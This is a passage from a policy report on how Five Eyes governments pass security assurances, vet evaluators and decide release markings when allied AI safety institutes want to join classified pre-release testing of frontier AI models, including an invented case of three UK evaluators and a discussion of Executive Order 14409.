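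Finally, each government has to vouch for its people with a security assurance, an official confirmation that a person or company is cleared to a stated level. The UK Government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) explains that bilateral agreements require each country to have a National Security Authority, which is ultimately responsible for protecting the classified information they cover. This body is unrelated to the American signals intelligence agency with the same initials. Assurances go from government to government, so an evaluator cannot just show her hosts a certificate. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from the DCSA, the American defence agency that handles industrial security, describes this channel for work on NATO contracts.

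The US government can sometimes rely on British vetting of an American company's managers. If a British firm owns an American company that needs classified information for one contract, and the company has not put in place the usual barriers against foreign control, the US government can in exceptional circumstances still give it a limited approval for that contract alone. Most of the company's senior managers may then be British citizens, provided that the United States has an industrial security agreement with Britain and has obtained assurances about them from the British government.

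The rules are less helpful when an evaluator is a citizen of one country and works for an employer in another. Under the American rules for NATO information, a foreign national's clearance certificate comes from her country of citizenship. If the same approach applied to model review, an American host would need an assurance from Canada about a Canadian on UK AISI's staff, even though Britain had vetted her. A British assurance might be enough under the 1961 agreement, but the hosts would be wise to settle the question before she travelled.

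### Agreements with Australia, Canada and New Zealand

The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security of Information Agreements / Arrangements (SIAs)* (2024) lists the countries whose agreements with Australia provide for sharing classified information with industry, including all four of Australia's Five Eyes partners. The department describes the agreements as setting "reciprocal security standards", but it uses "reciprocal" loosely. Both sides protect each other's information to an agreed standard, and neither issues a clearance because the other has done so.

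The department also warns that an agreement does not give "blanket approval" to release anything. Officials and companies must follow a separate process for foreign release, along with any security instructions for the project. People who fail to safeguard the information can go to prison. An Australian official who wanted to send a classified evaluation to London would therefore still need permission, even with an agreement on how to protect it.

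According to the Government of Canada's *International bilateral security instruments*, Canada has negotiated these agreements for more than seven decades, and each one sets up a shared protocol for handling classified or protected information. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which does the government's buying, acts as the designated security authority for exchanges that involve industry, according to its *International security*. The British list *Industry Security Notices (ISNs)* (2022) includes an industrial security arrangement with Canada on handling and sending classified and protected information.

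The United States also has general security agreements with Canada and New Zealand, and Britain presumably has something similar with New Zealand. All five countries belong to the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group, which writes common templates and procedures so that each pair of governments need not design its own. The duties are therefore probably much the same across the group, although the details may differ.

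Most of these documents were written with defence contractors in mind. Canada's instruments help its suppliers bid for foreign contracts in sectors such as defence, aerospace and nuclear energy. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI is part of a defence ministry, but the 1961 agreement is between the two governments as a whole, so it could presumably cover an exchange between the institutes. An evaluator relying on one of the narrower industrial arrangements would need to check that it covered her work.

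### What the UKUSA Agreement adds

The Five Eyes partners also have the UKUSA Agreement. In the original text, the British and American signals intelligence boards agreed to exchange the products of interception, code-breaking, translation and other work on foreign communications.

UKUSA makes sharing signals intelligence the normal practice, whereas a general security agreement covers how governments protect information once they have decided to share it. Even so, the United States often withheld information from Commonwealth countries, according to histories of the agreement. Countries outside the five, such as Norway and Germany, have had looser arrangements with the group and do not share automatically.

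UKUSA probably does little for someone who reviews AI models, because neither an American company's unreleased model nor a log of the model's mistakes is a product of work on foreign communications. The agreement might apply to a cyber test that the NSA built from intercepted messages, but that test would be signals intelligence, so the evaluator would need admission to the relevant compartment.

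The five signals intelligence agencies may well apply common standards to the people they admit, since they handle one another's most sensitive secrets, but each admits people individually. A UK AISI evaluator with DV clearance is not admitted just because the UK signed the agreement.

The British and American governments released the 1946 text in June 2010. It had been so secret that Australia's prime minister did not learn of it until 1973. Much of what the agencies have agreed since the 1950s is still secret, including exactly how they divide their work. For ordinary classified reports, the American National Disclosure Policy matters more. It governs the release of classified military information to foreign governments, and the Pentagon provides it only to officials who need it. A British evaluator can therefore know that her clearance is acceptable but be unable to read the rules that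 apply to her request.

### American reciprocity covers only American agencies

Foreign clearance holders who ask about "reciprocity" have usually come across an American policy under which one US agency accepts another's clearance decision about a person. Congress required this in 2004, directing that clearances be transferable "between and among government agencies", according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Reciprocity Policy*. The current rules are in Security Executive Agent Directive 7, *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018), which the Director of National Intelligence issued as the official responsible for clearance policy across the government.

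If a CAISI employee with a Top Secret clearance wants to move to the NSA, the NSA must look her up in the government's clearance databases and decide within five business days of receiving the request whether to accept the existing decision. If it accepts the decision, it can't ask her to fill in a new questionnaire or start new checks unless something has changed. It may require a polygraph, but it can't reject her earlier investigation just because she hasn't taken one. Instead, it makes a preliminary decision and then schedules the test.

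Under the directive, an agency may refuse to accept another agency's clearance if new information casts doubt on the person, if the investigation is more than seven years old, or if an agency has suspended or revoked the person's eligibility. It may also refuse if the earlier decision was temporary or limited. For an official visit, the host agency must accept an active clearance from another agency however old the investigation is, although this does not extend to temporary clearances or longer secondments. A CAISI employee with such a clearance can therefore attend a classified meeting at the NSA without a new vetting decision, provided that she needs to know what the meeting will cover.

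None of this applies to a British evaluator who wants to attend the same meeting. The directive applies to US executive branch agencies and to the bodies that American law or an American official has authorised to investigate and decide on clearances. Britain's vetting service is not one of these bodies, and a DV decision is not an executive agency's eligibility decision. The directive's authority comes from American statutes and presidential orders, which bind the NSA but cannot make a foreign service follow American standards. The United States can still choose to rely on a foreign service's vetting, and does so through general security agreements.

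American agencies have been reluctant to accept even one another's clearances. The Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy, called this reluctance one of the most vexing parts of the clearance system and cited a 2004 study by a Defense Department research centre that blamed "turf and trust". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Investigative Reciprocity* still says that an agency "may" accept an earlier decision, while the directive says that agencies "shall" accept one unless an exception applies.

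The Energy Department and the Pentagon argue over clearances even under one president, but recognition between countries requires less of the host. An American agency that hires someone from another agency takes on responsibility for her access for years and perhaps across many subjects. An agency that receives a British visitor for a two-day briefing only has to trust London's assurance for that briefing. This probably explains why recognition can work between five governments with different vetting systems, while conversion does not exist.

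### Citizenship and the Limited Access Authorization

Citizenship is the main legal obstacle to converting a foreign clearance. An older Defense Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations provided that "only U.S. citizens" should receive a personnel clearance, with exceptions for compelling reasons such as special expertise. Kyzer tells foreign clearance holders the same thing. A British citizen with DV and 20 years in intelligence work therefore does not qualify for an ordinary American clearance.

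In rare cases, the United States grants a non-citizen a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). The industrial security rules require that a specific government contract urgently needs the person's unique or unusual expertise, and that no American who holds or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract must approve. The authorisation covers specified information up to SECRET, and the government does not grant temporary access while it considers the request.

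Kyzer points out that an LAA is not a security clearance. It also does not transfer between agencies, because Directive 7 excludes limited eligibility from reciprocity. The exclusions in the industrial security rules would bar LAA holders from much of the most useful material in a model review.

| What an LAA does not cover | Possible example in a model review |
|---|---|
| TOP SECRET information | An assessment of an unreleased model at that level |
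| Nuclear weapons information | Questions on weapon design from an Energy Department laboratory |
| Intelligence information | A cyber test that draws on intercepted messages |
| Communications security information | A test of whether a model can attack government encryption |
| Information that an American official has not approved for release to her country | A report closed to British citizens |
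| Information from a third government | Classified Australian results that Canberra has shared with Washington |

NATO information is also excluded, unless the holder is a citizen of a NATO country that certifies her clearance and she needs the information for a specific NATO contract.

The LAA could still be useful for some AI work. For example, an American contractor building a SECRET test of whether models can help someone spread a disease could ask the government to authorise a British specialist if she were the best available. She would see only the material for that contract.

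Someone from UK AISI would probably not qualify, however expert she is. A US defence security checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025) reserves the authorisation for non-citizens who are not representing a foreign government or other entity. A British biologist hired as an individual by an American contractor could meet that condition, but an evaluator sent to Washington by the institute to review a model could not. The British government would have to send the Americans an assurance about the evaluator's clearance, and the Americans would have to accept it for that visit.

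## How is a clearance passed to a partner government?

The British government sends the Americans its assurance in a request for visit, a form that names the visitor, the place, the dates and the purpose. The evaluator's hosts use the form to decide whether to admit her and what to show her.

Such requests are routine in defence. The Pentagon and its contractors host thousands of official foreign visitors a year, according to *Foreign National Visits and Assignments Program*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon office that sets the policy. The published guidance covers defence and intelligence work, so applying it to AI testing is an inference. The British and American AI institutes agreed in 2024 to transfer expert staff, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow classified testing, so both institutes have reason to use a similar channel. But the defence rules may not apply to them automatically,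 because both are civilian bodies.

### From the invitation to the secure room

The host acts first because the request needs an American official who wants the visit. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* guidance, last updated in April 2026, a British visitor who needs to see marked information must have a contact in the US Defense Department. Without one, the American company she is visiting must hold an export licence or similar approval, and the request form must quote it. An AI developer therefore can't invite a British evaluator to a classified session on its own authority.

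In Britain, the visitor fills in most of the form and gives it to her organisation's security officer, who checks that her clearance is correct and will stay valid for the whole visit. If she works for a defence contractor, the officer sends the form to the Ministry of Defence's International Visits Control Office, which completes it and forwards it to the British Embassy in Washington. The office does not normally handle visits by government staff to government sites. UK AISI's evaluators are civil servants, so their own department would probably have to approach the embassy. The form must also state the clearance in full, as SECRET or TOP SECRET, so someone in Britain presumably changes SC to SECRET before the form goes to the Americans.

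The embassy then enters the request, with the security assurance, in the Foreign Visits System, the Pentagon's database for such visits. Under the Department of Defense directive *Visits and Assignments of Foreign Nationals* (2005), the assurance confirms the visitor's clearance and need-to-know, and certifies that the British government will protect what she learns in line with its agreement with the United States. Later rules may have changed some of these details.

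Pentagon visit offices review the request, but a valid clearance is only some of what is required. Before officials at the site admit the visitor, they must confirm that four conditions are met. Someone with the authority to release the information must have approved its release, or an export licence or exemption must cover it. The visitor must need the information, her government must have provided the assurance, and the site must have agreed the time, place and security measures.

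Under the rules in the eCFR, the US government can approve a foreign visitor's request to see classified information at an American contractor, deny it or decline to decide. If the request is approved, a US agency sponsors the visit and sets out what the contractor may disclose, but the contractor can still turn the visitor away. An AI developer that held classified contracts and hosted the test itself could therefore refuse a British evaluator whom both governments had approved.

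The government declines to rule on a visit that does not support one of its own programmes, which DCSA's *FAQs — International Operations* calls a "non-sponsored" visit. The visit can still go ahead if the contractor has an export authorisation for the information and official notice that the visitor's government provided the assurance. A denial does not bar the visitor from the building, but her hosts may then discuss only public information with her.

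Contractors must also not tell a foreign visitor how much the government has authorised her to see, or what limits it has imposed. If an evaluator's hosts showed her a model's cyber results but nothing on biology, she could not tell whether nobody had run the biology tests or whether she was not allowed to see them. Her report might then describe a gap in the testing that did not exist.

The visitor cannot normally take classified material away with her, since only official couriers may have custody of it. If a foreign visitor arrives with a SECRET disc that her government did not send through official channels, the contractor has to report it to the DCSA. The British ministry asks for five working days' notice before anyone hand-carries classified material to the United States. An evaluator who wanted to run UK AISI's own classified test questions in Washington would therefore have to arrange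 the transfer of the questions as well as her own visit.

| Step | Who acts | What passes | Published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The American host, with a government contact | Purpose, site and dates | No fixed time |
| Certification | The visitor, her security officer, then the visits office or her department, and the embassy | Request for visit, with the security assurance | About five working days where the British visits office handles it |
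| Decision | Pentagon visit offices and the host site | Approval with disclosure instructions, a denial, or a notice that the government declines to decide | The request must be in the American system 30 working days before the visit |
| Access | The host site's security staff | Entry to the approved sessions, and any computer access | The approved dates |

The DCSA lists a lead time of 21 working days, and the British ministry lists 30. The British figure is safer for planning because it is longer and the ministry updated its page recently. The ministry also warns that the Pentagon's visit system shuts down around the New Year. For short-notice visits, the American system requires 14 days, and the British visits office accepts emergency requests only in exceptional circumstances, with a letter from the host explaining why the visit can't wait.

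The ministry lists minimum notice of six weeks for visits to Australia and Canada and four weeks for visits to New Zealand, and it advises adding a week for British checks. A foreign visitor who needs to see marked information at a British defence site must apply 20 working days ahead.

Under British rules, the two sites can arrange a visit directly if it involves nothing above OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and both countries belong to the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group, as all the Five Eyes do. The Pentagon's directive is stricter because it also covers access to Controlled Unclassified Information.

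### Visits, exchanges and embedded officers

A single visit suits one meeting or one test. Under American rules for contractors travelling abroad, it normally lasts 30 days or fewer, while the British office will process an outward visit that remains valid for up to a year. Either way, the approval covers only the sites and subject on the form. The parties can amend the request to add visitors, but not to add a site or bring the start date forward.

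A recurring visit allows any number of trips to the same sites on the same subject for up to 12 months. This could be the most useful type of visit for model testing, since an institute could get approval before it knew which model it would test. But the form would have to describe the subject broadly enough to include a model that did not yet exist, and the host government might not accept that. Each new model could also need its own release decision.

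Under the eCFR rules, a foreign national can have an extended assignment at an American contractor's site only when a contract or government agreement makes it essential. The contractor normally also needs a technology control plan, which sets out what the visitor may see and how the site will prevent access to anything else. According to the DCSA, the controls can include badges, escorts and separate work areas.

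The 2005 directive requires a legally binding international agreement for a posting inside the Pentagon's own organisations. A foreign liaison officer represents her own government, whereas an exchange officer fills a job in the host organisation and works for it. "Embedded officer" usually means an exchange officer. Cooperative programme staff work on joint projects that the two governments have agreed in writing.

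| Arrangement | Basis | In secure rooms | On classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single visit | Approved request | The approved sessions, on the approved dates | Probably no account of her own; the host would operate the system |
| Recurring visit | Approved request lasting up to a year | The same sites and subject each time | Probably the same as for a single visit |
| Liaison officer | International agreement, plus a letter setting out what the host may disclose | What the letter allows, while she represents her own government | Only information that the host may release to her government |
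| Exchange officer | International agreement, job description and written disclosure guidance | What her job requires, within the guidance | The same limit as for a liaison officer |

The entries for networks on short visits are inferences. The directive's limit on computer access applies to all foreign nationals but does not specify who should have an account.

An exchange officer may share an office with American colleagues for years without getting the same access. The directive limits her access to the level that American policy allows for release to her government, with no exceptions to accommodate a posting. If a network mixed releasable test results with American-only ones, the host would have to separate them before giving her an account. She might therefore be refused access because of how the host had built its computer system.

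UK AISI might find the exchange programmes hard to use, because the directive defines foreign exchange personnel and liaison officers as officials of a "foreign defense establishment" and the institute belongs to Britain's science department. A British defence official could take such a posting and work on AI, but an AISI evaluator would probably need a separate agreement. The directive also requires the NSA to run its own system for foreign visits and postings. Since the June order gave the NSA a central part in measuring models' cyber capabilities, a British evaluator invited to that work might not go through the ordinary Pentagon process.

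### How long vetting takes

If the evaluator doesn't already hold a clearance, her own government has to vet her before it can send an assurance.

| Clearance | Latest published result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| UK CTC and SC | 36% finished on time (November 2022) | 25 days |
| UK DV | 54% finished on time (November 2022) | 95 days |
| US Secret level | 85 days on average (January to March 2026) | 40 days |
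| US Top Secret level | 148 days on average (January to March 2026) | 75 days |
| Australian NV1 | Median of 70 business days (year to November 2026) | 70 business days |
| Australian NV2 | Median of 105 business days (year to November 2026) | 100 business days |

The British figures come from *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), a report by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending auditor. The vetting service was recovering from delays at the time. Only 7% of DV cases met the target in April 2022, and nearly a third of the DV cases in 2022–23 took more than 180 days. DV renewals were slower still, averaging 255 days in November 2022. Departments can ask for priority treatment for no more than 3% of their requests.

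Ministers have since said that the service has recovered. In April 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that it was still meeting its targets for every type of clearance, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange, *Defence* (2026). He declined to publish detailed figures, saying they could prejudice national security. Without them, outsiders can't tell how many days an SC now takes. The targets may also have changed, since the government reviews them regularly.

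The American figures are newer. They come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, issued by the Performance Accountability Council, which is responsible for vetting reform. The Top Secret average was 205 days one quarter earlier, so the improvement is large, and the council projected a small further fall for April to June. But these averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Including them raised the April to June average for Top Secret-level investigations, which are only one stage of the process, from 67 days to 82.

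Contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs reported that the fastest 90% of cases in the last quarter of 2025 took an average of 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in December 2025 that official data on clearance times were not reliable enough for the Director of National Intelligence to oversee the system. The direction of the trend is probably right, but the exact number of days is less certain.

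The Australian figures, which AGSVA updated on 26 November 2026, are in business days, so 105 days is about five months. They are medians, which a few very slow cases hardly affect, so they are not directly comparable with the American averages.

A pre-deployment test can be very short compared with these vetting times. The June order allows at most 30 days of early access, and UK AISI's findings on Mythos came six days after the announcement. Testing periods may differ elsewhere, but a government that started DV or Top Secret vetting when a model arrived would normally finish long after a 30-day window closed. Even SC vetting, at its 25-day target, would leave almost no time for testing.

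A visit request is too slow for the 30-day window, even for someone who already holds a clearance. Thirty working days is six weeks, and the DCSA's shorter figure of 21 working days would use up nearly all of the window. American agencies are much quicker with one another's staff. Accepting an already vetted person takes up to two days within the Pentagon, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

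### A constructed example with three evaluators

This invented case assumes that the defence procedure applies to UK AISI. On Monday 1 March 2027 a developer gives the US government an unreleased model for 30 days. A Pentagon agency invites three UK AISI evaluators to a five-day test of the model's hacking ability at a contractor's secure site in Virginia. The first three days are classified SECRET. On the fourth day the group discusses a TOP SECRET annex, and on the fifth an intelligence agency gives a codeword briefing. The developer has agreed to the visit, no export licence is needed, and the United States has released the SECRET and TOP SECRET material to Britain.

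Ruth is a British citizen with SC, Owen is a British citizen with DV, and Meera is an Indian citizen with SC.

| Stage | Ruth (British, SC) | Owen (British, DV) | Meera (Indian, SC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British certification | Certified for SECRET | Certified for TOP SECRET | Britain can confirm its vetting, but not on India's behalf |
| American decision | Accepted for the SECRET sessions | Accepted for the SECRET and TOP SECRET sessions | Delayed, and probably refused |
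| SECRET test | Admitted | Admitted | Stopped unless the Americans accept Britain's assurance and may release the material to her |
| TOP SECRET annex | Stopped | Admitted | Stopped |
| Codeword briefing | Stopped | Stopped unless the agency has admitted him to the compartment | Stopped |

Ruth's problem is her clearance level, because the British exception for supervised access to TOP SECRET does not cover an American annex. If the institute applied for DV for her on the day of the invitation, and the vetting service met its 95-day target, she would have it in June at the earliest.

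Owen has the easiest path, but his clearance could still delay him. If his DV were due for renewal during the test week, his security officer could not confirm that it was valid for the whole visit. He also needs admission to the compartment for the codeword briefing, and the ordinary request may not be enough to get it.

Meera has passed the same British check as Ruth, but the 2005 directive calls for an assurance from the visitor's government and limits the visitor's access to what the United States may release to that government. Read literally, both provisions refer to India, which has neither vetted her for this work nor sent her. British officials could argue that she works for them and that they answer for her, and an American official might find a way to agree. That would take time, and she would probably end up attending only the unclassified sessions. A Canadian in her place would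 have a better chance only if Canada itself had cleared her.

The dates are a problem for all three. If the embassy entered the request on 1 March, the 30-working-day rule would allow the visit from 12 April, about two weeks after the developer's 30 days ended. Ruth and Owen could attend in time only if the Americans accepted a short-notice request or the institute already had a recurring approval for that site and subject.

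## Who decides whether a cleared ally may see classified results?

In the invented Virginia test, Owen could read the TOP SECRET annex only because the example assumed that the United States had released it to Britain. His DV clearance made him eligible, but an American official still had to approve the annex's release to Britain, and could have refused even with no doubts about Owen's reliability.

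That official considers what the United States would gain or lose if another government knew the contents. A report on a model's hacking ability might describe a software flaw that the NSA still exploits, or draw on a source inside a third country. Vetting Owen again would not reduce the risk of sharing such a report.

### American release markings

American officials usually write the release decision beside the classification at the top of a document. NOFORN means "not releasable to foreign nationals". REL TO is followed by a list of the countries that may receive the document, and FVEY stands for all of the Five Eyes.

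| Marking | Meaning | Position of a UK AISI evaluator with DV |
|---|---|---|
| NOFORN | No foreign government or foreign national may see it | Refused unless the originating agency changes its decision |
| REL TO USA, GBR | The United States may share it with Britain | May read it if she needs to, but may not send it to Canada |
| REL TO USA, FVEY | The United States may share it with all four partners | May read it if she needs to, and her Canadian counterpart may also receive it |
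| RELIDO | Designated disclosure officials may decide without asking the originating agency | Has to wait for one of them to decide |
| ORCON | Recipients need the originating agency's permission to pass it on, even to another American agency | Depends on which recipients the agency has approved |
| None | Nobody has recorded a decision | Has to wait for a disclosure official to decide |

A REL TO marking permits sharing a document but does not require anyone to send it, so an ally may never learn that the document exists.

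American authors mark each paragraph separately, and the marking at the top of the document must reflect the strictest one. If one paragraph of a 40-page evaluation is NOFORN, the whole document is NOFORN. An ally could be refused 39 pages it could safely see because nobody had separated them from the restricted one.

### The officials who decide

Two sets of American rules cover most of the classified results that an ally might want.

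The National Disclosure Policy divides classified military information, which the Defense Department produces or controls, into eight categories, including applied research and military intelligence. For each category, it sets the highest classification level at which departments may release information to a given country without special approval. Foreign disclosure officers make routine decisions under written delegations, and an interagency committee considers exceptions.

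A public Pentagon directive from 1992 sets out the tests for releasing classified information to allies. The release must fit American foreign policy and military security, and the recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does. The benefit to the United States must at least equal the value of the information, and officials may release only what the purpose requires. British vetting helps meet only the protection requirement, since it is part of how Britain protects secrets.

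The same directive warns officials not to give a foreign government the false impression that the United States is willing to share something. An American planning a joint classified test with UK AISI should therefore settle the release decision before describing the classified part.

Intelligence has its own rules, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 403, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2013. Each intelligence agency has a senior official responsible for foreign disclosure, and trained officers under that official make decisions. They too must identify a benefit to the United States. The directive separates disclosure, which means showing or telling a foreign recipient something, from release, which means giving the recipient a copy to keep. A British evaluator might therefore be allowed to see a model's results in Maryland but not to take a copy back to London.

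The NSA belongs to both systems because it is a Defense Department agency and an intelligence agency. The rules for its AI test results probably depend on whether it treats them as intelligence. CAISSI, in the Commerce Department, belongs to neither system. The 2009 executive order on classified information lets an agency share another agency's information with a foreign government under the applicable rules or with the originating agency's consent. If a CAISSI evaluation used questions from one agency and attack methods from another, both would probably have to agree before it went to the British government.

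### National-only markings in Britain and elsewhere

British officials have the same power over British information. Under Cabinet Office policy, they can mark a document UK EYES ONLY or name the foreign countries that may see it. Without the originator's consent, nobody may give a document marked this way to other foreign governments or their citizens, even inside the United Kingdom. Read literally, this rule covers the foreign nationals on UK AISI's staff. British defence companies need separate approval from the Ministry of Defence before releasing classified equipment or information abroad.

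Suppose GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, helped UK AISI write a cyber test and marked it UK EYES ONLY. A CAISI evaluator with a TS/SCI clearance could not read it, just as a British evaluator could not read a test marked NOFORN. The two institutes could then reach opposite conclusions about the same model and be unable to compare the questions they had used.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand have national-only markings as well. Australia has two. Documents marked AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) are for Australian citizens. A few defence and intelligence agencies may show documents marked AGAO (Australian Government Access Only) to cleared officials from the other Five Eyes countries who are on exchange or long-term posting with them. A British evaluator posted to one of those agencies could therefore read some documents that the agency would not send to the British government.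 Other Australian departments treat AGAO like AUSTEO, so a posting to a civilian AI institute would not give her the same access.

### Canada asks London for an American result

Suppose an NSA team tests an unreleased model and writes a SECRET report on its ability to break into industrial control systems. Only the UK has asked for the report, so the team marks it REL TO USA, GBR and sends a copy to UK AISI. Three weeks later, the Canadian institute asks UK AISI for the report. The Canadian evaluators hold Canadian Secret clearances, which both the UK and the United States accept.

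UK AISI cannot send the result to Canada without the originator's consent, because the marking leaves Canada out. A British official who sent it anyway could commit a crime. Section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 covers damaging disclosures, made without lawful authority, of confidential information that Britain obtained from another state.

To share an NSA finding whose marking excludes Canada, the United Kingdom has to ask the United States for permission or suggest that Canada ask. The NSA could agree and change the marking, refuse, or write a less detailed version that Canada may have. Intelligence agencies call this version a tearline because the shareable text once sat below a line where the reader could tear the page. A tearline might tell Canada that the model can attack a certain kind of controller without explaining how. Canada could then warn a power company but couldn't check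 the NSA's finding.

Britain needs the NSA's consent before showing Canada a report released only to Britain, even though the United States shares secrets with Canada every day. British officials do not know why the NSA left Canada out. The NSA may not have considered Canada, in which case consent should come quickly. Or part of the report may come from a source who agreed to its release only to Britain, and the British copy would not necessarily show this.

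If UK AISI paraphrases two paragraphs of the NSA report in a British document, the American information in them is still restricted, and the institute must remove it or get US consent before sending the document to Canada. The US government does not own the results of the institute's own test of the same model, so the restriction does not cover them. But if the institute chose that test because of the NSA report, the choice could reveal what the NSA had found, so a careful official would still ask Washington before sharing the results.

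The NSA could have avoided most of this by marking the report REL TO USA, FVEY from the start. Marking reports this way is probably the easiest improvement to model testing. It requires the author to consider Canada, Australia and New Zealand before any of them asks, and to leave out anything they are not allowed to see.

States respect originator consent partly because they fear that a partner will otherwise share less in future. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London made the British government publish seven paragraphs summarising what American intelligence had told Britain about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had detained. David Miliband, the Foreign Secretary, had argued that publication would damage intelligence sharing. The judges gave originator consent great weight but did not treat it as absolute, and they took into account that an American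 court had already made similar facts public. The Justice and Security Act 2013 later restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures.

### Executive Order 14409 and allied governments

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a new kind of classified result but does not specify which foreign governments may see it. Section 3, which sets up the classified cyber benchmark and the voluntary framework for early access, does not mention allied governments.

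The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others before designating a model. The order does not define "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the benchmark that sets the threshold is classified. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes a post by David Sacks, a former White House adviser, saying that the framework should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". The post is a useful guide to what was intended, but it is not part of the order.

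In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. An ally would also struggle to catch them. If UK AISI found that a model could break into a well-defended network, it could not tell whether the NSA's benchmark had measured the same ability or where the American threshold lay, unless the United States released those details. The NSA would probably have originated much of this material, so Britain would have to request it from the agency whose judgment it wanted to check.

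The order lets the government share its assessments with researchers as well as developers. The researchers need not be American, so a British evaluator could in principle be included, though she would still need a release decision for anything classified. The order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the NSA can keep sharing with GCHQ through their existing channels. A result could reach the British government that way without reaching UK AISI.

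Access to the model raises a different problem, which depends on the meaning of "trusted partners". The government gets early access before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government may help to choose. If UK AISI is a trusted partner, it has to wait until after the government gets access. The order describes the partners' purpose as promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example, so the drafters were probably thinking of banks and power companies.

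If UK AISI is not a trusted partner, the order does not require a developer to wait until a set date before giving it the model. Section 3 also cannot be used to authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. On this reading, which is closer to the text, a developer could give UK AISI access on the same day as the federal government. The Federal News Network article describes the window more broadly, as 30 days before release to "any other organizations", which would put UK AISI behind the federal government. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic for much the same thing in September. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Washington had reversed the request by mid-October.

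An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, which was later cut to 30 days. Sacks welcomed the cut because it let companies take part without delaying releases, and he said the lawyers who draft such orders had told him that the 30 days were calendar days. The cut is a problem for allied evaluators because an ordinary visit request would have fitted into the longer window.

*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, compiled by Rosen and O'Brien on the day of the order, collects comments from staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. One of them, Theo Bearman, raised the related concern that the benchmarking happens entirely inside the government, whose evaluators might not keep up with the number of new models. He proposed standards that would let qualified third parties test them. Bearman does not mention allies, but an allied institute would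 be an obvious candidate because it already has secure facilities and cleared staff.

Liu would bring in outsiders too, but she suggests federally funded American research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Officials may find her proposal easier to accept because it would improve the checking without raising any foreign disclosure problem, but it would not give Britain access to the results. There is also a security argument for limiting access. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Any copies held abroad would need protection as well.

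### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August 2026. A White House official confirmed that the administration had finished it and would discuss it with industry, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

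*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers have read the rules, while most open-source developers got no preview. It is not publicly known whether any allied government has read the rules.

Protect Democracy, an American campaign group, asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress. But the order calls the framework voluntary.

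The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The best public account of the reply is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small site Bot Mutiny, which summarises the government's letter and index. The Information's briefing, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, adds that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

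One of the records is the framework, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which is seven pages long and dated 31 July 2026. The government's grounds for withholding it include Exemption 1, which protects information properly classified in the interest of national security, so at least part of the framework seems to be classified. If so, Britain needs a release decision just to read the rules on early access, and a developer with a copy could not simply show it to UK AISI to explain a delay.

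The letter refers to "grave damage" to national security, which does not identify the classification level because American rules define the three levels by "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage".

Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, mostly emails, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already approving partners five weeks before it finished the framework. It withheld the partners' names partly because they came from confidential customer lists. This suggests that most trusted partners are the developers' customers, which fits the narrow reading of the order, although a foreign government can be a customer too.

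Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions, so a judge could still order some disclosure. Congress has also pressed for more openness on unclassified matters, and in August it began asking about CAISSI's silence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The newest account comes from mid-November, when officials met at the White House and discussed pre-release testing under the June order. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on Bloomberg's, says that testing is still voluntary. It mentions neither allies nor a decision to publish the framework. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, is also the Director of National Intelligence, whose office issues the directive on releasing intelligence to foreign governments, so he is unusually well placed to decide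 whether the partners may see AI test results.

### Nuclear evaluation

The benchmark in the June order measures only cyber capabilities. Bearman wants the designation to reflect nuclear, biological and chemical risks too. Even if the government agreed, a foreign disclosure officer could not release the most sensitive nuclear results.

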